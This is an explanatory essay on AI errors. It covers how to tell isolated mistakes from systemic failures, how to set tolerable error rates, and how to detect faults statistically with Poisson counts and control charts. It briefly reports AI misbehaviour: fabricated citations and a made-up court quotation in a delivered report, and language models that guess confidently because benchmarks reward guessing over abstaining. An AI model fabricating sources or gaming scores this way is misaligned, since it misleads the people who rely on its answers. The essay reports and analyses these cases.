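# Errors in AI systems: which to tolerate, how to find and correct them, and how to tell isolated mistakes from systemic failures

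## What makes an AI error isolated or systemic?

Every AI system makes some errors. Software that reads medical scans may mark a harmless shadow as a tumour, a benefits system may miscalculate a payment, or a chatbot may quote a fare rule that does not exist. Some errors are isolated and affect only one case. Others are systemic, meaning they come from a flaw that will keep producing the same error until someone finds and fixes it. The people responsible for the system have to work out which kind they have found, because the remedies differ. A radiologist can correct one misread scan in a minute, but if the software is flawed, the hospital may have to recheck a year of scans and stop using the product.

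Engineers faced this problem long before AI, with valves, aircraft and telephone exchanges, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Errors, faults and failures

An error is a single wrong output or action of an AI system. A fault is a flaw that can cause errors, whether in the model, software, data, configuration or staff procedures. A failure occurs when the system stops doing what it should for its users. For example, last year's income limit left in the settings of a benefits system is a fault. Each claim the system wrongly rejects because of the old limit is an error, and the failure occurs when the claimant doesn't receive the money. One fault can produce thousands of errors, or none for years.

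Standards define "fault", "error" and "failure" differently, and even put them in different orders. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a causal chain in which a fault causes an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system, and the error causes a failure if it reaches the user. Many errors never reach the user, because the system overwrites the wrong value or never needs it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) notes that the terms lack consistent meanings across standards and adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a software engineering vocabulary. There the error comes first. It is a human mistake that puts a fault in the software, and the fault can produce a failure when the program encounters it.

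*Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of university lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand that quotes the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, puts the terms in a third order. An error is a deviation from the correct value that is still within the permitted limits, a failure is the moment when performance leaves those limits, and a fault is the broken state that follows. Some engineers therefore use "fault" for the cause of a failure and others use it for the resulting state, so anyone comparing two incident reports has to find out which sense the investigators meant.

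### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers also sort failures by cause. In IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, a random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives the standard's definition of a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors can remove. Replacing the part fixes a random failure, but after a systematic failure, a new part of the same design will also fail when the same conditions return. According to a note from ISO/TR 12489, reproduced in the *Random Failure* entry of the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, a systematic failure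 occurs with probability 1 once its conditions are present.

Software failures are systematic. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explained in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that software is pure design. Nothing in it wears out, so its failures come from design mistakes. A program that fails once on a particular combination of inputs, internal state and timing will fail on that combination every time until somebody removes the fault. But they also thought the word "systematic" somewhat misleading, because it can lead people to think that probability doesn't apply. The word describes how a fault shows itself. Failures are still unpredictable, because nobody knows which inputs will come next or which of them the program will get wrong.

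Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes the same idea down for trained models. A model that no longer learns is a fixed function, and the same input always gets the same output, right or wrong. Let Pr(x) be the probability that input x turns up in use, and let w(x) equal 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then, summing over all possible inputs:

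P(failure) = Σ w(x) · Pr(x)

The only randomness is in which inputs the system receives, Pr(x). Suppose an AI system that reads medical scans gets every image from one make of scanner wrong and every other image right. Its failure rate is 0.1% in a hospital where 1 image in 1,000 comes from that scanner, and 20% in a hospital where one in five does. The software is identical in both hospitals, but a failure that happens daily in the second looks like a rare accident in the first.

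Pai assumes that the same input always produces the same output. Products that use large language models often break this assumption, because the software picks each piece of text at random, weighted by probabilities the model computes. This randomness resembles that of a worn part, but nothing has degraded, and a fresh copy would behave no better. Pai's sum still applies if w(x) becomes the probability that the system goes wrong on input x. If that probability is 0.05, about 5 in 100 runs on that input will go wrong on any copy, and only changes to the model, its settings or the software around it will alter that rate.

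Average accuracy does not show whether a system fails on the same tasks every time or succeeds and fails on the same task from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. The paper calculates a consistency score by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Two agents can both have 50% accuracy, but one that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0.

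Actual agents fail consistently on some tasks and intermittently on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports ten attempts at each task by Agent S3, an agent that operates a computer and in this test ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times, so it failed every time on roughly 22% and had mixed results on roughly 42%. A tester who saw one of the mixed tasks fail and then succeed might blame bad luck, but a success on the second run is weak evidence that the error was a one-off. In ordinary software, Avižienis and colleagues call faults that people cannot reliably trigger again "elusive", and they judged that most of the faults left in large, complex programs are of this kind.

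Khlaaf is more sceptical about probability than Littlewood and Strigini, and considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety with methods that assume random failures. Khlaaf also argues that these methods do little to uncover the design problems behind the failures. This second criticism seems right, because knowing a failure rate does not show which flaw to fix. But a failure rate for a stated mix of inputs is still the best available estimate of how often failures will occur, and Littlewood and Strigini claim little more for it than that.

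### Why copies matter

People fail at random too. In a scheme from ISO/TR 12489 that Lundteigen and Rausand reproduce, a slip in routine work is a random human failure, while a failure caused by lack of training or a mistake in the written procedure is systematic. A driver who runs a red light because she is tired has failed at random. Her lapse is almost no evidence about the driver in the next car, who has different habits and may have slept well.

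The inference is much stronger for a fleet of driverless cars. Suppose one car misreads a temporary traffic light on a trailer. Every car with the same software version uses the same trained model and will tend to make the same mistake at such a light, so a single error is evidence about the whole fleet. The fleet will also encounter these lights often. If an ordinary driver encounters one every ten years, 5,000 cars that each drive as much as she does will encounter about 500 a year.

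Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several components or copies fail together. Because of such failures, an identical second copy can be a poor check on the first. According to Avižienis and colleagues, identical units do protect against hardware faults, since parts tend to break independently, and repeating a run can get past a software fault that is hard to reproduce. They recommend separate designs to protect against reproducible design faults. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, extend the concern to groups of AI agents and cite recent experiments in which agents running on the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together.

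An error in one copy of an AI system will not always appear in the others. A small difference in the situation, such as another camera angle or a request to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", may change the output. Operators also run different versions with different settings. If the software chooses its outputs at random, each copy has the same probability of making the error, but they will not all make it on the same occasion. An error in one copy is therefore a good reason to look for a fault in all of them, but it doesn't show how often the others will repeat it. Copies also make repair easier than it is with human drivers, because a developer who has found the fault can correct every car with an update.

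### Two separate questions

An AI error is isolated if there is no sign of a cause that would produce similar errors above the tolerated rate, and if the normal checks can handle it. The tolerated rate is how often the people responsible have agreed in advance to accept a given kind of error at a given severity. An isolated error can still have a cause. If software failures are systematic in the engineers' sense, almost any AI error has a cause that could produce it again. A failure is systemic when errors that share a cause, across cases or copies, exceed the tolerated rate, or when the checks that should catch and correct errors have broken down. Avižienis and colleagues judge dependability in much the same way, counting a system as dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable.

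Whether errors share a cause is a separate question from whether detection and correction worked. As these invented examples show, detection and correction can work on errors that share a cause and fail on errors that don't.

| | Detection and correction worked | Detection or correction broke down |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of a shared cause above the tolerated rate | Isolated error. A scan reader marks a harmless shadow on one image, and the radiologist dismisses the mark. | Systemic failure of the checks. A benefits system misreads one smudged payslip, and the claimant's appeal joins a pile that nobody reads. |
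| Shared cause above the tolerated rate | Systemic failure, contained. After an update a scan reader misses small nodules on images from one make of scanner. A weekly audit finds the pattern, and the hospital withdraws the update and rereads the images. | Systemic failure on both counts. A benefits system applies last year's income limit to every claim, and staff decide appeals by running the same system again. |

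The smudged payslip is harder to classify. An investigator who looked only at the software would correctly find nothing to fix, but because nobody reads the pile, the next claimant's error will also go uncorrected, whatever it is. A single missed error, by contrast, can occur even when a check is working. Radiologists overlook things, and a check designed to catch 95 errors in 100 will still miss 5. The distinction depends on whether the check would probably catch the next error of the same kind.

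The two questions are not fully independent, because an AI system can weaken the checks on its own work. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many of the most consequential failures in deployed systems have this effect. Users stop verifying answers after a long run of good ones, and an organisation may keep a human reviewer who lacks the time, evidence or authority to reject anything. The article is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common such failures are, but it gives a good reason to examine the checks separately.

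The EU AI Act uses a similar term, "systemic risk", to mean large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models (models with many different uses). The old income limit in the benefits system is a systemic failure but not a systemic risk in that sense. Whether repeated failures make a product legally defective is a separate question.

### The model, the product and the organisation

A failure can lie in the model, the product built around it, or the organisation that uses the product. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The product adds data feeds, search tools, instructions, permissions and screens. The organisation chooses the product, configures it and supervises its use.

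In Avižienis and colleagues' account, a component's failure becomes a fault in the larger system that contains it. When a model misses a nodule, the model has failed, but the product can still compensate, for example by sending doubtful images for a second reading. If the product does not, the hospital has a faulty reading in its files, and the patient depends on a radiologist noticing the error.

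Sometimes no single part seems to have failed. Pan and colleagues describe how a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Retraining the model would do little, since the outdated document would still be in the collection.

Researchers divide the levels differently. Pan and colleagues use four: technical components, the agent's operating loop, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and its governance. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) divides an AI system into data, model, computing infrastructure, code and people. The split into model, product and organisation is coarser, but it is based on who can act, which is what a regulator or customer usually needs to know.

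Deciding the level at which a real failure occurred takes judgement. Pan and colleagues discuss a report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government, which cited works that do not exist and included a fabricated court quotation. They class it as primarily a component failure. But the firm also delivered the report, and anyone could have discovered the false citations by looking up the references, so the case for calling it an organisational failure is at least as strong. Pan and colleagues do allow that a severe incident may span several levels.

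The level also affects how far a shared cause reaches. A fault in a model can affect every product that uses the model, including products from unconnected companies. A wrong setting affects the users of one product. A bad procedure, such as deciding appeals by running the same system again, affects every system the organisation handles that way, and it persists after the organisation replaces the model.

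## How much error should be tolerated?

An error counts as isolated only if its cause would not push the error rate above a level that people have agreed to accept, so somebody has to choose that level. Most AI systems cannot reach zero, the obvious choice, or can reach it only by becoming useless.

### Why zero does not work

Suppose a hospital uses software that scores each scan for how likely it is to show cancer and marks every scan above a cut-off. In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 scans show a cancer. With a low cut-off, the software marks 95 of the cancers but also 990 healthy patients. A higher cut-off reduces the false alarms to 99 but finds only 80 cancers. Marking every scan would avoid all misses, and marking none would avoid all false alarms, but either would make the software useless. A better model can reduce both kinds of error, but as long as some healthy tissue looks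 like cancer, moving the cut-off to reduce one kind increases the other.

The right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed cancer does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the software should mark any image with more than a 1 in 21 (about 5%) chance of cancer. About 20 of every 21 images just above that cut-off will be false alarms. The hospital accepted these errors when it chose the cut-off, so one more of them doesn't indicate a fault in the software.

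Developers of language models face a similar choice, because a model can either answer a question or admit that it doesn't know. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum rate for such errors at the pretraining stage, when a model learns to imitate the statistical patterns of a huge collection of text. Developers train the resulting base model further before they release it.

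The proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Take a large set of statements, half of them true and half drawn at random from the plausible false ones, and try to sort them. Any base model can do the sorting, because it gives every possible text a probability. Count a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Then:

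error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is often tiny compared with |E|. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and those statements' share of the kind of text it is trained to imitate. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the gap were large, simply rescaling those probabilities could improve the model's training score.

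To see how the formula works, suppose the training text never mentions Ana's birthday, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, which puts the cut-off at 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the sorter rejects them all. This is correct for the false statements but not the true ones, giving an error rate of one half. The formula then gives a minimum of 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0, or 99.725%. A model that picks a date at random will be wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.726% of the time, just above the minimum.

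We can estimate how many facts a collection of text leaves out, even though nobody can list them. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

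This bound is narrower than the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, which Kalai and colleagues reject. A program that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" will never hallucinate. The bound allows this because the program is badly calibrated, as measured by δ, and further training can also make a model less calibrated in this sense. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the bound, from Kalai and Vempala (2024). That version no longer guarantees any hallucinations once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts, unless one adds an assumption about the facts' probabilities.

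Other errors come from a poor model and disappear with a better one. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, counts letters reliably. A customer can therefore demand almost perfect spelling and counting. For obscure birthdays, the only way to get close to zero errors is to let the model decline to answer.

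### Confidence thresholds and the cost of abstaining

Many tests of language models discourage them from saying "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Guessing on such a test can raise a model's score but can't lower it, and developers use the scores to choose between models. OpenAI's article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, almost always answered and got slightly more questions right than the newer one, but it was wrong three times in four.

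The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, which is a slip.) The hospital's cut-off follows the same logic, with the harm of each error in place of points.

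Applying these penalties to OpenAI's figures reverses the ranking of the two models. The scores are per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −212 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −651 |

Neither model was told about a penalty before the test, so the negative scores do not show how either would have behaved if it had been. In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring rule in each question. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four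 still scored below zero, which is the score for abstaining on every question.

The experiment also tested a simple correction, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and right answers, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. With the rule stated, the correction raised every model's score at every penalty. These results support the claim about incentives more than the use of thresholds as a safeguard, because the models were still far too confident.

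A threshold works only if a model has a usable measure of its own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence predicted abstention in all four models it tested. The link was modest. For GPT-4o, the better of two measures based on the model's internal probabilities accounted for about 15% of the variation in abstention. The confidence that models stated in words was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped predict abstention.

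When a system abstains, someone else may have to do the work. The cautious OpenAI model made 49 fewer errors per 100 questions than the older one and gave only 2 fewer right answers, but it left 52 of the 100 unanswered. If a benefits system handles a million claims a year and passes 5% of them to staff, the staff receive 50,000 claims. At 20 minutes each, that is enough work for about ten full-time employees, and claimants will have to wait if the office hires nobody. The staff will make mistakes too, probably more often than usual, because the software passes on the hardest claims.

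The formula also doesn't help anyone choose t. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which varies with the task and the user, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, which is fine for a test, but a hospital or a regulator needs a reason for the threshold it chooses.

### Ways to set the limit

The most direct method is to multiply how often each kind of error occurs by how much harm it does, then add up the results. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a false statement about how much weight a lift can carry. As a similar example with invented numbers, suppose a pharmacy chatbot gives a wrong opening time once in 100 answers, at a cost of €5 for the wasted trip, and a dangerous dose once in 100,000, at a cost of €1 million. Wrong opening times then cost an average of 5 cents per answer, and dangerous doses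 cost €10. The method is valuable because it stops a low overall error rate from hiding a rare and terrible error. But it requires putting a price on injury, and the rate of the worst errors is usually the least certain number in the calculation. Simple addition also lets enough wasted trips outweigh a death, which many people would reject.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" rather than to a fixed number. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may stop only when the money, time and trouble needed to reduce the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to it. This method keeps up with technology best, because safeguards become compulsory as they become cheap. But it can leave a high risk in place if every remedy is expensive, so the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace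 regulator, added rough upper limits on the yearly risk of death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001): 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Another weakness is that the company usually knows the most about what a safeguard would cost and has a reason to estimate high.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and then to add controls for any they can't eliminate. The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Providers must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance.

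Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and providers must declare that level in the instructions for use. Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 sets a number. Article 9 also doesn't say who decides whether a residual risk is acceptable, so the provider will initially decide. The duty to define thresholds beforehand may therefore matter most, because it prevents providers from seeing the results and then calling them acceptable. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review.

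Another common standard is that a system should do no worse than a competent human. This is easy to explain, and it makes sense when the alternative to the software is a person. Waymo, for example, compares its driverless taxis with human drivers. But it is hard to decide which human to compare a system with. Among about 630 eye, skin and radiation specialists in *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% thought that an AI system for disease screening should outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% thought so for software that helps specialists make a diagnosis. Some wanted it to beat the best specialist. A system could also match a radiologist's error rate but make different errors, such as missing tumours that any radiologist would see.

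Regulators can also set an absolute target. A footnote to Annex II of EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The figure is "indicative", not binding, and is derived from accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The footnote lets manufacturers use other measures if these show that there is no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. Under the main text, manufacturers set their own criteria, taking into account accident data, competent and careful human driving, and the state of the art. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends the regulation but not Annex II, so the footnote still stands.

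An absolute target lets people calculate how many deaths they are accepting. If 10,000 driverless taxis each operate for 4,000 hours a year, a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows four deaths a year. But checking such a low rate takes an enormous amount of driving, and a target based on today's accidents can keep roads as dangerous as they are now. The European Transport Safety Council raised this last objection to the draft regulation; it wanted automated vehicles to be safer than current traffic and asked the EU to count serious injuries as well as deaths.

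The same regulation sets much stricter rules for particular situations. At up to 60 km/h, a vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If the pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The European Commission's 2026 amendment added rules for cars that park themselves, at no more than 30 km/h. These cars must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. Requiring zero collisions can be sensible where the task is narrow and the vehicle can almost always stop.

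Software companies often use an error budget, a method that Google engineers described in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016). If a company promises that its service will handle 99.9% of requests properly, the budget is the remaining 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million requests. Developers may keep releasing new features until the budget is used up, and then they stop and work on reliability. The method works well because the team agrees on this consequence before anyone has a reason to argue about it. But it suits failures that are easy to count and roughly equal in seriousness. A failed page load usually shows up in a log, while a wrongly rejected benefits claim may look like any other decision. A team also shouldn't treat a month with few wrongly rejected claims as permission to wrongly reject more the next month.

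Banks and insurers in Britain have to set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption an important service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable. They usually express it as a length of time. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, proposes that they also set one for correctness, because an AI system can get worse without ever going offline. In his example, a lender starts serving a new type of customer, and its credit model gradually makes worse decisions about them. The model still scores every application promptly, so a time limit would never reveal the failure. Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how many wrong decisions count as a breakdown of the service, to test the system regularly with cases whose answers they know, and to keep a manual alternative that staff practise. This is the only method here that treats declining accuracy as a failure of the whole service.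 It is still one author's proposal, and it doesn't specify how many wrong decisions to tolerate. Shelby also admits that monitoring is much harder when a firm rents a model from another company, which may change it without notice.

A regulator could combine these methods by setting a ceiling on deaths and serious injuries, requiring companies to go below it where they reasonably can, and letting them manage minor errors with an error budget.

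### Volume and unequal error rates

The number of people affected by errors depends on the number of cases as well as the error rate. A human who is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases makes 200 errors, while an AI system with half that error rate makes 10,000 errors, 50 times as many, if it handles a million cases.

Whether this is worse depends on what would have happened to the million cases otherwise. If people would have decided them all with a 2% error rate, they would have made 20,000 errors, and the software prevents half of them. But cheap software often leads organizations to take on cases they would otherwise have left alone. An agency that used to check 10,000 benefits claims for fraud may decide to check a million. For the additional 990,000 claimants, the right comparison is with no check at all, which carried no risk of a false accusation. The extra checks may be worth it because they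 catch real fraud, but they benefit taxpayers by a process that harms wrongly accused claimants.

Errors may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose that 950,000 of the million cases concern people with ordinary payslips, and the system is wrong in 0.5% of them, or 4,750 cases. The other 50,000 concern people with several part-time jobs, and the system is wrong in 10.5% of those, or 5,250 cases. The total is still 10,000 errors, or 1%, but the 5% of claimants with several jobs suffer more than half of them. If human officials were wrong 2% of the time for everyone, switching to the software would cut the error rate to a quarter of that for most claimants but raise it to about five times that for those with several jobs.

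An acceptable average error rate can therefore hide an unacceptable rate for one group. The simplest protection is to set a limit for each group whose rate might differ, as well as for the total. This is difficult in practice because small groups produce few errors to count and nobody can list every group in advance. The people with several jobs, for example, might become visible as a group only after they complain. Some trade-offs may be reasonable, such as accepting a slightly higher rate for one group while a company collects better data. But that group should not have to accept a fivefold increase because others have benefited.

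### Do people hold machines to a stricter standard?

Many people say they would accept fewer errors from a machine than from a person. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports the most quoted numbers, which come from an informal poll at a conference in a Danish hospital's radiology department in February 2022. For X-ray reports on knee osteoarthritis (wear of the joint), staff accepted an error rate of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. Respondents included radiographers, secretaries and administrative staff as well as radiologists.

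The averages come from 44 people, and the difference between them was statistically significant. But opinions varied widely. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) for AI was 8.8 percentage points, which was more than the average. The organisers excluded a 45th person as an outlier, who would have accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that answer would raise the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI. The poll is decent evidence that this department wanted AI to make fewer errors than humans, but not that radiologists in general accept those rates.

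*Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, an interview study in Sweden, found the same attitude among patients. The women thought any missed cancer would be devastating, but they were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI system, because they felt that people naturally make mistakes. Most expected medical technology to make none. Two gave another reason, which was that AI errors could be catastrophic because they are systematic, whereas a single radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage.

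*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a human make them, both or neither. They then chose whose future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model, and so had seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Participants also lost confidence in the model faster than in the human after similar mistakes.

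*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) studied how far the distrust spreads. In 13 preregistered studies, 3,724 participants read about mistakes made by an AI system or a person in public services. They generalized more from one AI system's failure to another AI system than from one person's failure to another person. They also saw AI systems as more similar to one another than people are.

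*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* asked people with a disease of the retina to rank different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. The options differed in several ways, including the error rate, whether the result was checked, and whether a human or an AI system made the decision. Patients cared most about the error rate and the check. They cared little whether a human or AI decided, and hardly at all whether the checker was human. Several nevertheless commented that doctors should not use AI at all. People may object to AI in principle and still choose it when they can see that it makes fewer errors. These findings seem to conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues' results, but the patients read about error rates and did not watch the system make mistakes.

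### Bias or sound inference?

Holding machines to a stricter standard than people could be prejudice or a reasonable response to the fact that software comes in identical copies. Simple arithmetic supports the second view in some cases. Suppose one in ten readers, human or software, has a serious weakness and misreads 20% of a certain kind of scan, while the others misread 1%. Before anyone has seen an error, a reader's expected error rate is 2.9%. After a reader misreads one scan, the chance that it has the weakness rises from 10% to 69%, and its expected error rate rises to about 14%.

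The calculation so far is the same for a human reader and a program. But suppose the reader is one of 50 radiologists whose weaknesses are unrelated. The expected error rate for the other 49 is still 2.9%, so the average for the whole staff rises only to 3.1%. If 50 hospitals use the same program on similar scans, the expected rate for all of them rises to 14%, so the two Swedish women were right to see a difference between human and AI errors.

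This reasoning is strongest when a system is new. If auditors have already checked a million scans and found 1% of them wrong, one more error barely changes the estimated error rate. A patient who still chooses a radiologist with a 2% error rate accepts twice the risk of a wrong reading. The reasoning also doesn't explain why participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study rejected the model. They were choosing between one model and one person for their own bonus, so it didn't matter how many copies of the model existed. Some had even seen the model outperform the person, and rejecting it after that looks like a real bias.

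The conclusion that Longoni and colleagues' participants drew is sound only if the two AI systems share something, such as a model, supplier or data source. Shelby points out that many financial firms do rely on the same few outside models. But an error in a hospital's scan reader is no reason to distrust an unrelated program that calculates pensions. Someone who hears only that "the AI" failed can't tell whether another system is related to it, and companies could help by saying which model they use.

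Running many copies of a system adds risk even when its average error rate is known, because the copies can all fail at once. A 1% chance of a million errors has the same expected total as 10,000 certain errors. The 1% chance is probably worse, because no hospital could recheck a million patients before some of them became seriously ill. This is a good argument for a separate, stricter limit on faults that could affect everyone at once, but a weaker one for demanding a lower rate of ordinary errors. If a system has a long, well-audited record in each group it serves, the case for tolerating fewer ordinary errors from it than from a competent human is weak.

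## How can chance errors be told from a shared fault?

An organisation that has chosen a tolerable error rate must still judge whether its system exceeds that rate, often from only a few errors. Chance will give even a system that performs as promised some bad weeks, and it can also hide a new fault. Statistical tests estimate how often chance alone would produce the observed errors. If it would do so often, the errors are little reason to suspect a fault, though they don't rule one out.

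### Baselines and exposure

Suppose a benefits system decides 100,000 claims a week, and its tolerated error rate is 1 in 5,000. The 100,000 claims are its exposure, the number of times an error could have occurred. The baseline is then 20 errors a week, and this week staff find 22.

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which, as ASTM's *A Primer on the Poisson Distribution and Applications in Quality Control* explains, counts events over a period of time or a region of space. The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson described it in a work on the probability of court verdicts. It suits cases with many opportunities for error, a small chance of error at each, and errors that don't make one another more likely. If the baseline is λ errors, the probability of exactly k errors is

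P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

For λ = 20, the probability of 22 or more errors is about 36%, so a system with no new fault would do at least this badly in more than one week in three. But if the system had decided only 50,000 claims that week, the baseline would be 10 errors, and chance would produce 22 or more in fewer than one week in 1,000.

Pan and colleagues use records of self-driving cars tested on California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019 to show how much exposure matters. The records count disengagements, not crashes. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode.

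| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (could be chance) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (could be chance) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove much further. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements, but its rate was seven times Waymo's.

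The Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count (the square of its standard deviation) equals its average, but the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice that. Possible reasons include changes in routes or in the fleet. Under the plain Poisson model, Waymo's improvement of 2% a month was almost twice its standard error, close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance. After Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, it was only 1.3 times the standard error, and they concluded that the honest course was to keep monitoring rather than report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained statistically significant after the same correction.

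### Control charts

Factories had to separate chance from faults long before software companies did. According to LIMSWiki's *Control chart*, engineers had noticed that constantly adjusting a process in response to defects increased variation and made quality worse. In a memo of 16 May 1924, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed a chart to prevent this. He distinguished ordinary variation, which comes from the many small influences that are always present, from variation with a special cause, such as a worn tool. Quality engineers call the ordinary kind "common-cause variation", a term unrelated to "common-cause failures".

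Developers can easily make the same mistake with AI. Retraining a model after every week with 22 errors changes a system that may have no new fault, and each change can introduce one.

A control chart plots each week's count around a centre line at the average, with limits three standard deviations above and below, as IEEE's *Control charts* describes. For Poisson counts, the standard deviation is the square root of the average. For the benefits system it is about 4.5, which puts the limits at roughly 7 and 33, so a week with 34 errors would trigger an investigation. For normally distributed (bell-shaped) data, these limits give one false alarm per 370 points on average, according to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control. The upper limit for the benefits system gives about the same rate, or one false alarm every seven years.

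A trigger of 34 errors a week gives few false alarms but is slow to detect a new fault. If a fault raises the average from 20 errors a week to 25, the chance of reaching 34 in any week is 5%, so the alarm will take 20 weeks on average. By then the fault will have caused about 100 extra errors. Lowering the trigger to 30 cuts the average delay to between five and six weeks but produces a false alarm about every 46 weeks. Which trigger is better depends on how much an investigation costs and how much harm the extra errors do.

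Counts can form a suspicious pattern even when all of them are inside the limits. NIST, the American standards agency, gives the example of 30 points, with the first 25 above the centre line and the last 5 below it. In that case, something has probably changed.

When a point falls outside the limits, the factory stops the process and looks for a cause. Maghsoodloo, in university notes on quality control, classes the alarm as false if nobody finds one. This rule is more dangerous with AI than with a lathe, because an engineer can usually see a worn tool, but many software faults are hard to reproduce. Failing to find a software fault is therefore weaker evidence that there was none.

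### Adding up small excesses

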